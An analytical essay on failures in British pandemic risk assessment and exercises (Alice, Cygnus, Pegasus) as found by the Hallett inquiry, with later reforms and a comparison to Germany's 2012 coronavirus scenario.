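In July 2024 Hallett identified five major flaws in how British governments assessed risk. The governments relied on a single pandemic scenario, planned for the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread, neglected how one emergency can set off others, overlooked long-term vulnerability, and failed to connect the assessments with the means to respond.

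She traced the reliance on one scenario partly to advice from February 2013. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the Department of Health that an outbreak on the scale of SARS was likely, but it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials used the SARS-sized outbreak in their scenario without the caveat, so anyone planning from it would conclude that a new disease other than influenza could not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

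Hallett says the scenario was based solely on SARS, but the Department of Health used MERS as its model in 2018. The 2019 figures support her account. They assume 200 deaths among some 2,000 cases, a fatality ratio of 10%, which is close to that of SARS and far below the 35% for MERS. Her criticism would apply to either virus, because health authorities had contained both.

Between 2008 and 2019 officials repeatedly stated in the risk assessments that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for it, the government provided no UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease. The inquiry obtained only an interim SARS plan from the Health Protection Agency, dated December 2003, and a 2014 MERS plan that Public Health England had written for its own use. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The failure to produce one does not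 settle the question, but the inquiry could compel disclosure and the department had every reason to find the plan. Few people can have been relying on it in 2019 if officials could not locate it four years later.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

The best contemporary evidence that prevention was neglected comes from Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017. In October 2013 he wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, to recommend approval of that year's National Risk Assessment. He said officials used it fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but only "variably" to decide how to prevent or reduce them. He made similar points to the Cabinet Office in June and October 2014, and told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

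Other officials had noticed the same weakness. Civil Contingencies Secretariat workshops in 2014 recommended more attention to prevention, and the Cabinet Office accepted the point in its work on the 2015 security review. In March 2017, a steering board overseeing what became the 2019 assessment held a meeting that Hallett calls a missed opportunity. Its members thought it admirable to support decisions about prevention, but did not want this to make the document less agile.

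Officials neglected containment in the influenza entries almost as a matter of principle. The Department of Health stated in 2014 that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, and that local measures could not be relied on to buy time. This judgement was defensible for influenza, which passes from one person to the next within days, but it became dangerous once officials used the influenza scenario to represent every pandemic.

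Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had run the department for eighteen months before the pandemic, so it suited him to blame a doctrine he had inherited. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Hunt's evidence carries more weight because it counted against him, as he had held the post for almost six years while the doctrine was in force.

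### The influenza strategy of 2011

The Department of Health published the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* in November 2011, after Deirdre Hine's review of the response to swine flu. It was the only UK-wide strategy for a disease on a pandemic scale, and it used the same assumptions as the risk assessments. Planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. Hallett concludes that people who called the country well prepared in 2019 meant that it could manage deaths on this scale.

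The strategy had merits. It aimed to protect society and the economy as well as health, called for a response in proportion to the danger, and said plans should be flexible enough for a range of scenarios, including an outbreak of SARS. It included much less on how to adapt them. It described the effect of measures to slow an epidemic as uncertain and did not mention suppression, which means cutting transmission enough to make infections fall. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their daily lives as far as possible, rely on them to follow advice voluntarily, and use legal compulsion only as a last resort. According to Hancock, ministers had chosen this policy deliberately and confirmed it in 2017.

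Hine's main recommendation had been that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response proportionate. The strategy included a table of responses to mild, moderate and severe pandemics, but Hallett found it too vague to use. The table described what hospitals should expect, such as being able to provide only emergency services, but gave little guidance on what different people should do. She wanted a strategy that paired a range of diseases with a range of measures and set out each measure's costs and side effects.

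The department did not revise the strategy before COVID-19, so it contained no lessons from MERS, the West African Ebola epidemic or any exercise after 2011. Officials recorded in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh", and a year later that it needed one within six months. The inquiry learned that officials used "refresh" to mean a minor update.

When COVID-19 arrived, the government abandoned the strategy, which Hancock called "woefully inadequate". Ministers had to devise a replacement during the emergency, without guidelines on when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described lockdown as "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". Because ministers never carried out the original strategy, nobody can know how well an adapted version would have worked.

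### Capacity, side effects and vulnerable people

Hallett argues that officials should identify a risk, build the means to prevent or respond to it, and then calculate the size of the risk based on what the country can actually do. The ability to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, for example, would probably reduce the risk from a pandemic. The two disease entries show how far British officials were from this approach. For a new infection with a limited number of cases, the Department of Health listed contact tracers, quarantine facilities and staff trained to use protective equipment among the things the country would need. For an influenza pandemic with 32.8 million people ill, the Department of Health and Social Care listed surveillance, extra health care, stockpiles, communications and arrangements for the dead, but not contact tracing or quarantine facilities. Officials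 did not have to work out how the country would trace contacts if a new disease caused 200,000 cases instead of 2,000.

Officials also paid little attention to side effects. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Katharine Hammond, who directed the secretariat, that its method did not capture well enough how one risk can amplify another, and she agreed that this was worth exploring. Official estimates of a pandemic's economic damage were inconsistent. For the same 750,000 deaths, the Department of Health put the cost of deaths and illness at £40 billion in 2014 and about £2 trillion in 2016, apparently because it had changed how it valued lives. Neither estimate included the cost of measures against the disease. Lockdown partly explains a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and a government board noted in April 2022 that a full risk assessment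 of such measures was still missing.

The 2019 influenza entry has a short section on vulnerable groups, which covers age and the loss of normal services but not poverty or ethnicity. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, who gave expert evidence on health inequality, told the inquiry that the country had entered the pandemic with depleted public services and declining health among its poorest people. It is uncertain how much a better entry could have done about this, since poor health takes years to improve and most of the remedies are outside emergency planning. But a better entry could have helped local officials work out in advance who would need help, because the government's definitions of vulnerability were too vague for that purpose.

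### The officials' replies and the "black swan" dispute

Hammond argued in the system's defence that no government can plan for everything. She said it used a few scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapted them to events. Her point about limited staff is fair, but one more pandemic scenario would have added little work for a department that had already considered the Black Death. Vallance also doubted the value of a specific plan for every disease and recommended general capabilities instead, which is close to what Hammond described. But the scenarios used to choose those capabilities were flawed because they never required mass testing or tracing.

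Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer from October 2019, told the inquiry he "half" agreed that officials had neglected prevention. He said they had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. He was right to defend that part of the planning, because hospitals and mortuaries need a figure for the worst outcome, and a scenario without countermeasures provides one. There should also have been a second scenario, in which the government tried to stop the disease.

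Officials could also point to near unanimity among expert advisers throughout the Western world that influenza was the greatest large-scale health emergency. Hallett accepts that it was, and remains, the greatest single pandemic risk. Sally Davies, Whitty's predecessor, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. Ranking influenza first was therefore sound, but it did not mean that the second-ranked risk would stay small.

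Several witnesses, including Hancock, went further and called COVID-19 a black swan, as did lawyers for his department, the Government Office for Science and Northern Ireland's Department of Health. The label, which comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book, excuses those who were responsible. David Alexander and Bruce Mann, the inquiry's experts on risk management, replied that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. The health department's own papers are also evidence against the claim. In 2016 its officials wrote that they expected new infections to arise abroad and that a respiratory one might spread widely. COVID-19 combined these possibilities, although the officials did not predict it.

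Hallett may have judged these officials with hindsight. Swinson conceded that, looking back, officials wished they had planned more broadly. The objection is strongest for lockdowns. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that no Western treasury he knew of had planned for keeping a whole population at home for months. The objection is weaker for contact tracing, quarantine and border checks, which were familiar measures that had helped to end SARS. Walport's letters and the pathogens committee's caveat also predate the pandemic by years, but in the passages that Hallett quotes, neither Walport nor the committee asked for a coronavirus scenario on a pandemic scale. Hindsight may have made the lack of such a scenario look like a more obvious mistake than it was. But officials had several warnings about the neglect of prevention, so hindsight cannot explain it away.

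### Revisions since 2021

Hallett reports that outsiders first reviewed the classified assessment in 2021, after the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so that January. The academy delivered its findings in September. Besides its advice on likelihood, it recommended a range of scenarios for every risk and a cross-government study of how risks affect one another.

The UK government adopted part of this in 2022. *Human, Animal and Plant Disease*, a chapter of that year's classified assessment, replaced pandemic influenza with a pandemic of an unspecified pathogen. Officials added variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. They still assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of the sick would die, resulting in about 840,000 deaths. They also added contact tracing that could expand with the outbreak to the requirements.

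Officials also rewrote the scenario for a smaller outbreak. In the new version, up to ten infected travellers arrive, about 2,000 people fall ill, a quarter of them die, and officials have to trace up to 200,000 contacts. The entry states that if containment fails, the result could be a large epidemic or a pandemic. This connected two scenarios that planners had treated as separate dangers up to 2019. Officials judged both scenarios more likely than before.

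The public register followed in August 2023, and its 2025 edition kept the general pandemic scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the current public entry, still assumes an influenza-like illness with no successful countermeasures and up to 840,000 deaths. It says that experts consider a respiratory disease the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but that the government also plans for diseases spread by touch, food, water, blood, sex or insects. The list of requirements is much longer than in 2019 and includes mass testing, stocks of protective equipment and border measures.

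In 2024, Hallett welcomed the new scenarios but called the improvements a work in progress. She noted that the 2022 assessment did not appear to mention interconnected risks and that its new guidance on vulnerable groups covered only the direct effects of an emergency. She recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios.

The most direct correction came in June 2026, when the UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), labelled the 2025 edition. It assesses 22 health risks and gives influenza and a novel coronavirus separate pandemic scenarios, which are the two highest risks. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people fall ill. The coronavirus scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year.

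The two scenarios rest on different assumptions, so comparing their totals is not a way to judge which virus is more dangerous. The influenza virus is assumed to spread through the population before anyone can stop it, while vaccines, testing and other measures help slow the coronavirus. The coronavirus scenario also assumes that an effective vaccine is developed and begins to reach people in about three months, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. COVID-19 killed about 51,000 people in the United Kingdom in its first six months, so the worst case for a coronavirus is roughly a repeat of that pandemic with a faster vaccine. Woolhouse had warned the inquiry that COVID-19 was possibly far from the top of the scale of potential pandemics, and that the next virus might be both deadlier and more transmissible.

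UKHSA responded to the criticism about vulnerable people. For most of the larger risks, its analysts examined the likely effects on five groups, including care home residents, prisoners and the poorest fifth of the population. They made less progress on connected risks, assessing almost every danger in isolation. Their only combined scenario is a bad winter of influenza, norovirus and other seasonal infections. They also did not model a pandemic for every route of transmission, which they acknowledge may make respiratory diseases look more dangerous by comparison. They say future editions may include a pandemic spread through sex or blood.

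## Exercises Cygnus and Alice and what became of their lessons

British officials also tested their pandemic plans in exercises, including two in 2016 that each resembled part of what happened in 2020. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated a coronavirus outbreak that was still small enough to contain. Exercise Cygnus, in October, simulated an influenza pandemic that had already spread across the country. The two scenarios matched the officials' risk assessments, which separated pandemic influenza from smaller outbreaks of new diseases.

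### Exercise Alice

Alice took place in London and tested how England would cope with what its organisers called a "large-scale" outbreak of MERS. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Staff from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England took part, and the Welsh and Scottish governments sent observers. Duncan Selbie, Public Health England's chief executive, told Hallett's inquiry that the agency expected a few hundred cases at most from diseases of this kind.

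The participants concluded that hospitals would need trained staff, protective equipment, beds and specialist equipment from the start. They spent much of their time discussing whether to restrict people's movement. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before, and the participants wanted to know how. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, whether to use hotels, and what the law allowed. One suggestion was to ask people to stay at home, with daily contact from health specialists.

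Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. They included developing a test for MERS with a plan to expand its use, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different groups of contacts. The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for assigning the actions but never did.

Christopher Wormald, who became the department's most senior civil servant in May 2016, told the inquiry that staff had carried out some of the actions "partially". They did not finish the South Korean paper or the planning for quarantine. The department had started investigating quarantine methods in East Asia, but put the work on hold in a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had not resumed it by 2020. In September 2016 the department's board had recognised that there would be "significant issues" if the country had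 to track or quarantine thousands of people.

The outcome of the action on testing is less clear. In January 2017, Public Health England acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity in a future outbreak, but was confident that it had done everything possible about this. Selbie told the inquiry that nobody had taken steps before COVID-19 to let laboratories expand quickly. In September 2020, the department concluded that studying the Asian response sooner "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier".

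Completing all 12 actions would not have prepared the country for COVID-19. A test designed for an outbreak of 50 people could have been far from ready for use on a whole population, and the quarantine paper might have recommended doing very little. But the South Korean paper would have cost almost nothing, and British planners would have learned from it that South Korea's government was preparing to contain the next coronavirus.

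Officials had heard much of this before. In June 2003, after the United Kingdom's first confirmed SARS case, they ran Exercise Shipshape, which highlighted contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and the need for a care home plan. The same year, Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, warned against relying on "quick fixes" each time a new threat appeared. He wanted permanent laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds.

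### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England ran Cygnus for the Department of Health from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums. In these forums, councils, emergency services and other local bodies plan together for emergencies. Officials had begun planning the exercise in 2014, but postponed it because of the Ebola epidemic.

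Most participants worked from their normal offices and communicated by email and telephone in real time. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, chaired one of the two ministerial meetings, and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired the other.

Exercise Cygnus was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would be affected, a vaccine was on order but not yet available, and there could be 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers described this as close to the country's worst-case planning scenarios. The projected death toll was nearer to the 210,000 to 315,000 in the 2011 influenza strategy than to the 750,000 in the classified risk assessment.

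In Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report, the organisers judged that the system for commanding an emergency was sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Some problems were in the plans themselves. At least eight other documents accompanied the 2011 strategy, and nobody had an overview of the response. Some plans and organisations named in the strategy no longer existed. Some bodies had no written procedures and relied on staff who remembered the swine flu pandemic, although that experience was being lost. Most of the eight forums had revised and practised their plans shortly before Cygnus, so the rest of the country may have been less ready.

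Public Health England identified 22 lessons, which it grouped under four "learning outcomes":

- The government should consider writing a "concept of operations", a single account of what each organisation does in a pandemic and how they work together.
- It should consider changes to laws and regulations that would help essential services to keep running.
- Officials needed to understand better how the public would react to a pandemic this severe.
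- Health care, social care and the services that deal with the dead needed more surge capacity.

The third finding came from observing the participants, who discussed mass burials and "population triage", a way of rationing hospital treatment when demand is overwhelming, but showed no sign of having considered how people would respond.

The fourth included a warning about care homes. The NHS planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, which it called "reverse triage", but local responders doubted that the care system could support them.

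### What the two exercises left out

Cygnus began too late in its simulated pandemic to test early containment, although participants could discuss measures to reduce transmission. In October 2020, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) acknowledged that the exercise had not been designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission.

It was sensible to test how hospitals and mortuaries would cope after containment had failed, but no other exercise covered the earlier stage on a large scale. Hallett found that none of the four nations had simulated an epidemic or pandemic of a new infectious disease. As a result, nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown before COVID-19.

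Together, Alice and Cygnus contained most elements of such a scenario. Alice involved a coronavirus and isolation measures, while Cygnus was national in scale and involved overloaded services. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had compared the two exercises to ask how the country might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic.

The organisers also did not assess how a pandemic might affect borders and transport. They assumed that British people abroad would want to return only for medical care, and in the exercise "repatriation" meant bringing home the bodies of people who had died overseas.

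Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the inquiry's experts on health inequality, examined documents from 12 exercises held between 2007 and 2018, including Alice and Cygnus. They found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

Ministers considered Cygnus in February 2017 at a National Security Council subcommittee meeting chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May. She noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting referred to the exercise's central finding that the country's preparations were insufficient.

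The ministers did ask for work on some of the subjects Cygnus had left out. They agreed that the government should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, and that planners should examine pandemics with different characteristics. They also wanted the Department of Health and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission.

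In March, the government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, with co-chairs from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its April work plan covered health and social care, deaths, staff absence, emergency legislation, communications and help for local planners. The plan left out all three of the ministers' requests about transmission and alternative scenarios.

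This omission is some of the strongest evidence that the failure was not simply due to ministers being unwilling to listen. They had been willing to consider restrictions on movement three years before COVID-19, but officials left the idea out of their programme. The subcommittee never met again, so it could not catch the omission at a later meeting. Starting work in 2017 might not have produced a good lockdown policy, but it could have identified some of the costs and legal problems before an emergency.

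The board soon fell behind. In August 2017 Hammond, the secretariat's director, warned the national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, that the Department of Health was under pressure and had committed too few resources. The work was originally due to be completed in early 2018. That April, Hunt and David Lidington, the Cabinet Office minister, told colleagues that "a lot has been achieved" but that more was needed to bring preparedness to an "acceptable level". They set out another year of work and promised an update in early 2019.

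Hancock, Hunt's successor, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". After its meeting in November 2018, the board did not meet again for a year. Officials recognised in November 2019 that they needed to "re-invigorate" it, but its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, after COVID-19 had begun to spread.

### Staff moved to no-deal Brexit planning

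During the year without meetings, the government was preparing in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. Its contingency plan was called Operation Yellowhammer. In January 2019, the secretariat told ministers that it was giving priority to no-deal preparations "from now on" and had paused all but a few essential activities.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) disclosed an internal government review of progress on the 22 Cygnus lessons. In it, officials wrote that the concept of operations had been the priority for the next year of influenza planning until they paused it for Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for a no-deal Brexit. They also moved staff to Brexit work and paused a draft strategy for community care, which they had sent to the devolved governments and medical colleges for comment in February 2019.

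The diversion affected the other governments too. Northern Ireland paused its work on health and social care throughout 2019. In November of that year, an official there wrote that the civil contingencies branch was "not fit for purpose" after years without enough money or staff. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer and partly because officials were unavailable.

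Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Hallett's inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, and Michael Gove, also a minister, agreed. The work had given the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, larger stocks of critical medicines, a better understanding of supply chains and closer contact with social care providers. Dowden had helped to oversee the diversion, so he had an interest in defending it, but these were useful preparations for any large emergency. They did not include a revised pandemic strategy or a plan for care homes.

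Brexit also cannot explain how the delay began. Hammond warned about resources in August 2017, and the board had missed its first deadline by April 2018, several months before no-deal work increased sharply. Hallett concluded that the board's work would have been late even without Yellowhammer. The secretariat was small, and the Cabinet Office had diverted staff to at least 32 other emergencies since 2009.

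### How many of the 22 lessons were finished

Hancock published the Cygnus report on 20 October 2020. In an accompanying statement, he said that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each to improve pandemic response plans" (Hansard, 2020). Lord Bethell, a health minister, had told the House of Lords in June that the government had accepted every recommendation and "taken on board" the report's advice (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

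Officials had reached a less favourable conclusion in their progress review, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* dates to 26 June 2020. Of the 22 lessons, they counted eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as ongoing, so 14 were unfinished. The table gives some examples.

| Lesson | Status in June 2020 | Progress |
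|---|---|---|
| Rationing and expanding hospital care | Complete | Officials had written internal briefing papers; in November 2019 the NHS was still developing guidance for its staff |
| Meetings between the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers | Complete | The meetings were taking place as part of the COVID-19 response |
| Use of antiviral drugs | Ongoing | The government had a stockpile and kept its plans under review |
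| Expanding social care | First year complete, second paused | Officials had finished a policy paper but stopped the next stage of the work |
| Managing excess deaths | Ongoing | A national framework was in draft; capacity in some areas was probably well below what planners assumed |
| Effects of school closures | Ongoing | Officials had drafted a power to close schools, but the lesson about effects on society remained open |
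| Public communications | Paused | The chief medical officers had agreed a draft strategy in May 2018 |
| Updating pandemic plans and guidance | Paused | The revised national strategy had to wait for all the board's other work |

The count is a rough measure. Antiviral planning will always be "ongoing" if officials keep reviewing it, so that label makes the result look worse than it was. Other labels were generous. For example, officials marked the lesson on expanding hospital care as complete because briefing papers existed, but Hallett listed surge planning for health and social care as unfinished. The review also counted meetings and data collection that began after COVID-19 arrived as progress, so the position in January 2020 was probably somewhat worse than the count suggests.

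The order of the work caused the most damaging delay. Officials could not update the 2011 strategy until the board had finished everything else, and they could not complete the concept of operations, which would have set out how organisations should work together, until all four nations had agreed the new strategy. Public guidance also depended on the update, and the Welsh government appears to have decided to wait for the new British strategy too. A delay in any part of the programme could therefore hold up all of these documents.

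Hancock's public statement was narrowly true, since officials could point to some action under each lesson, but it was misleading about preparedness because it did not distinguish finished work from work that had stopped. His private assurance to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, is harder to defend. Hancock (2020), in *Publishing the report into Exercise Cygnus*, told Johnson on 2 October that there were "no major gaps in our implementation", although officials had listed the national strategy, social care and the management of deaths as unfinished three months earlier.

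In the same letter, Hancock acknowledged that some work was continuing and that other emergencies had competed with it. But he recommended publication partly as a chance to tell "a positive narrative", and proposed material to reinforce the message that the government had addressed the lessons. When an MP later asked when and how each lesson had been implemented, the department repeated that it had acted on all of them and gave examples, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*.

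### Work that proved useful

The government did complete some valuable work after Cygnus. Officials across the four nations prepared a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, and the Department for Education worked from 2017 on a clause allowing the government to close schools and other places of education. The draft bill became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, which ministers brought to Parliament that March.

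The health department also set up a group to advise on ethical questions, such as fair access to treatment. The department had "sleeping contracts" with researchers, which it could activate at the start of a pandemic. After Cygnus, it widened three of them to include serious infections other than influenza, and it used one to study public communications during COVID-19. Planning to bring back retired health workers helped increase staff numbers.

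Departments sometimes benefited from taking part in the exercise. The prison service developed its influenza policy with health officials and used it in the first stages of COVID-19. Water companies had reviewed how they would operate with many staff absent, and officials reported no significant disruption to supplies. The Scottish government had worked on the same 22 recommendations, and eight remained incomplete, compared with 14 in the UK review. The unfinished Scottish work included fitting protective masks to individual staff, although in 2016 two other exercises had highlighted the importance of protective equipment.

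These successes mostly helped the government manage a pandemic after it had spread. They were useful in 2020, but completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have created a national testing and tracing system, because the exercise had not tested the need for one. Some of Alice's 12 unassigned actions were more relevant to preventing infections, although Alice was a much smaller exercise.

### Secrecy and its effects on councils and care homes

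Public Health England finished the Cygnus report in July 2017. Hancock told Johnson that it had gone to every participant at the time, and the distribution list included all the local resilience forums. But Hallett found that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not know the report's conclusions. The association obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation took legal action.

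It learned of Alice even later, in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. No local government representatives had taken part in the exercise, and officials had not shared its report with them. The association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He said this after the pandemic had made the importance of quarantine obvious, but quarantine would clearly have involved councils, which could not plan for a proposal they had not seen.

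Hallett also found that private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing had been unable to learn from Cygnus or contribute to the discussion that followed. This mattered because participants in the exercise had questioned whether social care could take more patients from hospitals. During COVID-19, the government introduced new rules to speed up the discharge of patients who no longer needed acute care. Earlier access to the report would have given care providers a reason to ask who would supply the staff and equipment, though it is less certain that anyone would have found the money for them.

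The government resisted publishing the Cygnus report for months after the pandemic began. Dodds (2020) told ministers in May, in *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus*, that the department had so far refused requests for it from the public, members of Parliament and lawyers. That month the Guardian published a leaked version. According to Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020), two campaigners for disclosure said that the document released in October was identical to the leak and did not contain the full findings.

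Hancock gave three arguments for secrecy in his October letter. He said that ministers and officials needed to be able to discuss weaknesses candidly in private, that publishing details of extreme measures during a pandemic might confuse or frighten people, and that releasing one report would increase pressure to release others, including some on deliberate attacks.

The concern about attacks is reasonable, but it supports withholding only particular details or reports. The need for candour explains why officials might keep early discussions private, but not why care providers still lacked the findings three years after the exercise. The risk of alarming people during COVID-19 would have been smaller if the government had published the report in 2017.

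Hallett thought that openness might have prompted outsiders to comment and Parliament to ask more questions. That is plausible, because a public deadline would have made the year without board meetings harder to overlook. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the people responsible for the strategy, the Alice actions and the board's work plan already had the relevant reports.

### The government's response to the inquiry

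Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should test every stage, from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years, and address how to help vulnerable people. She also wanted outside experts to challenge the planning and a single online archive to hold exercise reports and plans. Each government should report to its legislature on preparedness at least every three years, with a timetable for the improvements it had accepted.

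In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) said that it "broadly agrees" with Hallett's recommendations. It promised a national exercise each year on one of the country's major risks, starting with a pandemic in 2025. It also agreed to publish the lessons from these exercises unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security. But it warned that a public report might take up to 12 months, rather than the three she had recommended.

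Ministers made a larger change to her recommendation on leadership. She wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, at least for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and give the Cabinet Office the main responsibility. The government kept the lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a greater role alongside them. It argued that the department with daily responsibility for a subject has the best knowledge and contacts. But the readiness board had also divided responsibility between the Cabinet Office and the health department, and neither had kept the work on schedule.

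The government did not commit to an independent statutory body to assess preparedness and advise ministers. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, noted that Hallett had called this the most important of her ten recommendations. Ministers accepted the need for independent advice but wanted more time to decide how to provide it. They said elected governments must remain responsible for policy and spending.

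That principle does not rule out the body Hallett described, since it would advise and assess while ministers would still decide. A permanent body could have asked in 2019 why the board had stopped meeting, though it could not have forced ministers to provide more staff.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett welcomed the government's broad agreement and hoped that a wider review of national resilience would help to achieve the reforms. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, replied on 4 April in *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025) that the review would address how to bring more independent scrutiny into the system.

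### Exercise Pegasus

The promised pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. The government called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Every government department was due to take part, along with the devolved governments, public agencies and local resilience forums.

Pegasus filled two of the gaps left by Cygnus. It simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, not influenza. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. The three main days of the exercise covered the outbreak's emergence, containment and mitigation, and took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Officials planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

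Local planners had already found problems during Solaris, a smaller preparatory exercise. Feedback from the seventeen resilience forums that took part mentioned "inconsistent guidance" and "resource challenges", according to *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ. Participants in Cygnus had raised similar concerns nine years earlier. This time, the organisers planned to use the feedback in designing the main exercise.

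The government used early findings from Pegasus in a new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a trade association article, reports about £1 billion of investment in health protection. The strategy sets out how the government intends to improve its capabilities by 2030, but not how it would respond to a pandemic or who would do what. A separate response plan is meant to cover that. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* described the plan as under development, beginning with respiratory diseases.

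The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* says the full findings are due by winter 2026. If the exercise ended with the recovery phase in the summer, publication by then could come close to meeting Hallett's three-month limit. But councils and care providers will have waited more than a year for lessons from the first three phases.

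## Germany's 2012 coronavirus scenario and Norway's risk analyses

German officials had imagined a large coronavirus pandemic seven years before COVID-19. British planners had prepared for influenza and assumed that any other new disease would stay small. If that was their main mistake, Germany should have been much better prepared.

The German government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013) analyses two scenarios, an extreme flood caused by melting snow and a "pandemic caused by the Modi-SARS virus". The government reports to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on risks to the population every year. The interior ministry sent this report in December 2012, and the Bundestag published it on 3 January 2013 as printed paper 17/12051.

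German law requires the federal government to produce these analyses with the country's 16 states. A steering committee of federal ministries chose the hazards and approved the scenarios. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, led the work on the pandemic and modelled its course. Other federal agencies, including those responsible for vaccines, food, telecommunications and disaster relief, estimated the effects in their own fields.

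Like their British counterparts, the agencies used a reasonable worst case. They chose a virus like SARS because the 2003 outbreak had quickly pushed very different health systems to their limits. They also mentioned a new coronavirus, now known as MERS, which doctors had found in six patients since the summer of 2012.

### The course of the imagined pandemic

In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people through markets in Southeast Asia. The outbreak begins in February, but no one recognises how serious it is until several weeks later. Ten infected travellers bring the virus to Germany. Two of them, an exhibitor at a trade fair in the north and a student returning from China to a university city in the south, meet an unusually large number of people. Doctors in Germany find the first two cases before the official WHO warning arrives.

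The Robert Koch Institute assumed a population of 80 million with no immunity. Each infected person would infect three others, with three days between one infection and the next. After ten deaths, the authorities would begin to isolate patients, quarantine their contacts, close schools and cancel large events. From day 48 to day 408, these measures would reduce the number of people each patient infected from 3 to 1.6. People who recovered would be immune for about a year, after which a mutated version of the virus could infect them again. A vaccine would take three years.

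The result was three waves. The last two columns of the table give the number of people ill at once at the peak of each wave.

| Wave | Days | Total who fall ill | Ill at the peak, with measures | Ill at the peak, without measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–411 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| Second | 412–692 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| Third | 693–1,052 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

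The totals add up to 78 million illnesses, some of them in people who fall ill more than once. The institute assumed that about 10% of the sick would die, which gives

78 million × 0.10 = 7.8 million deaths.

The published death toll in Germany's scenario is "at least 7.5 million", about a third of the 22.1 million excess deaths that the WHO estimates for the whole world from 2020 to 2023.

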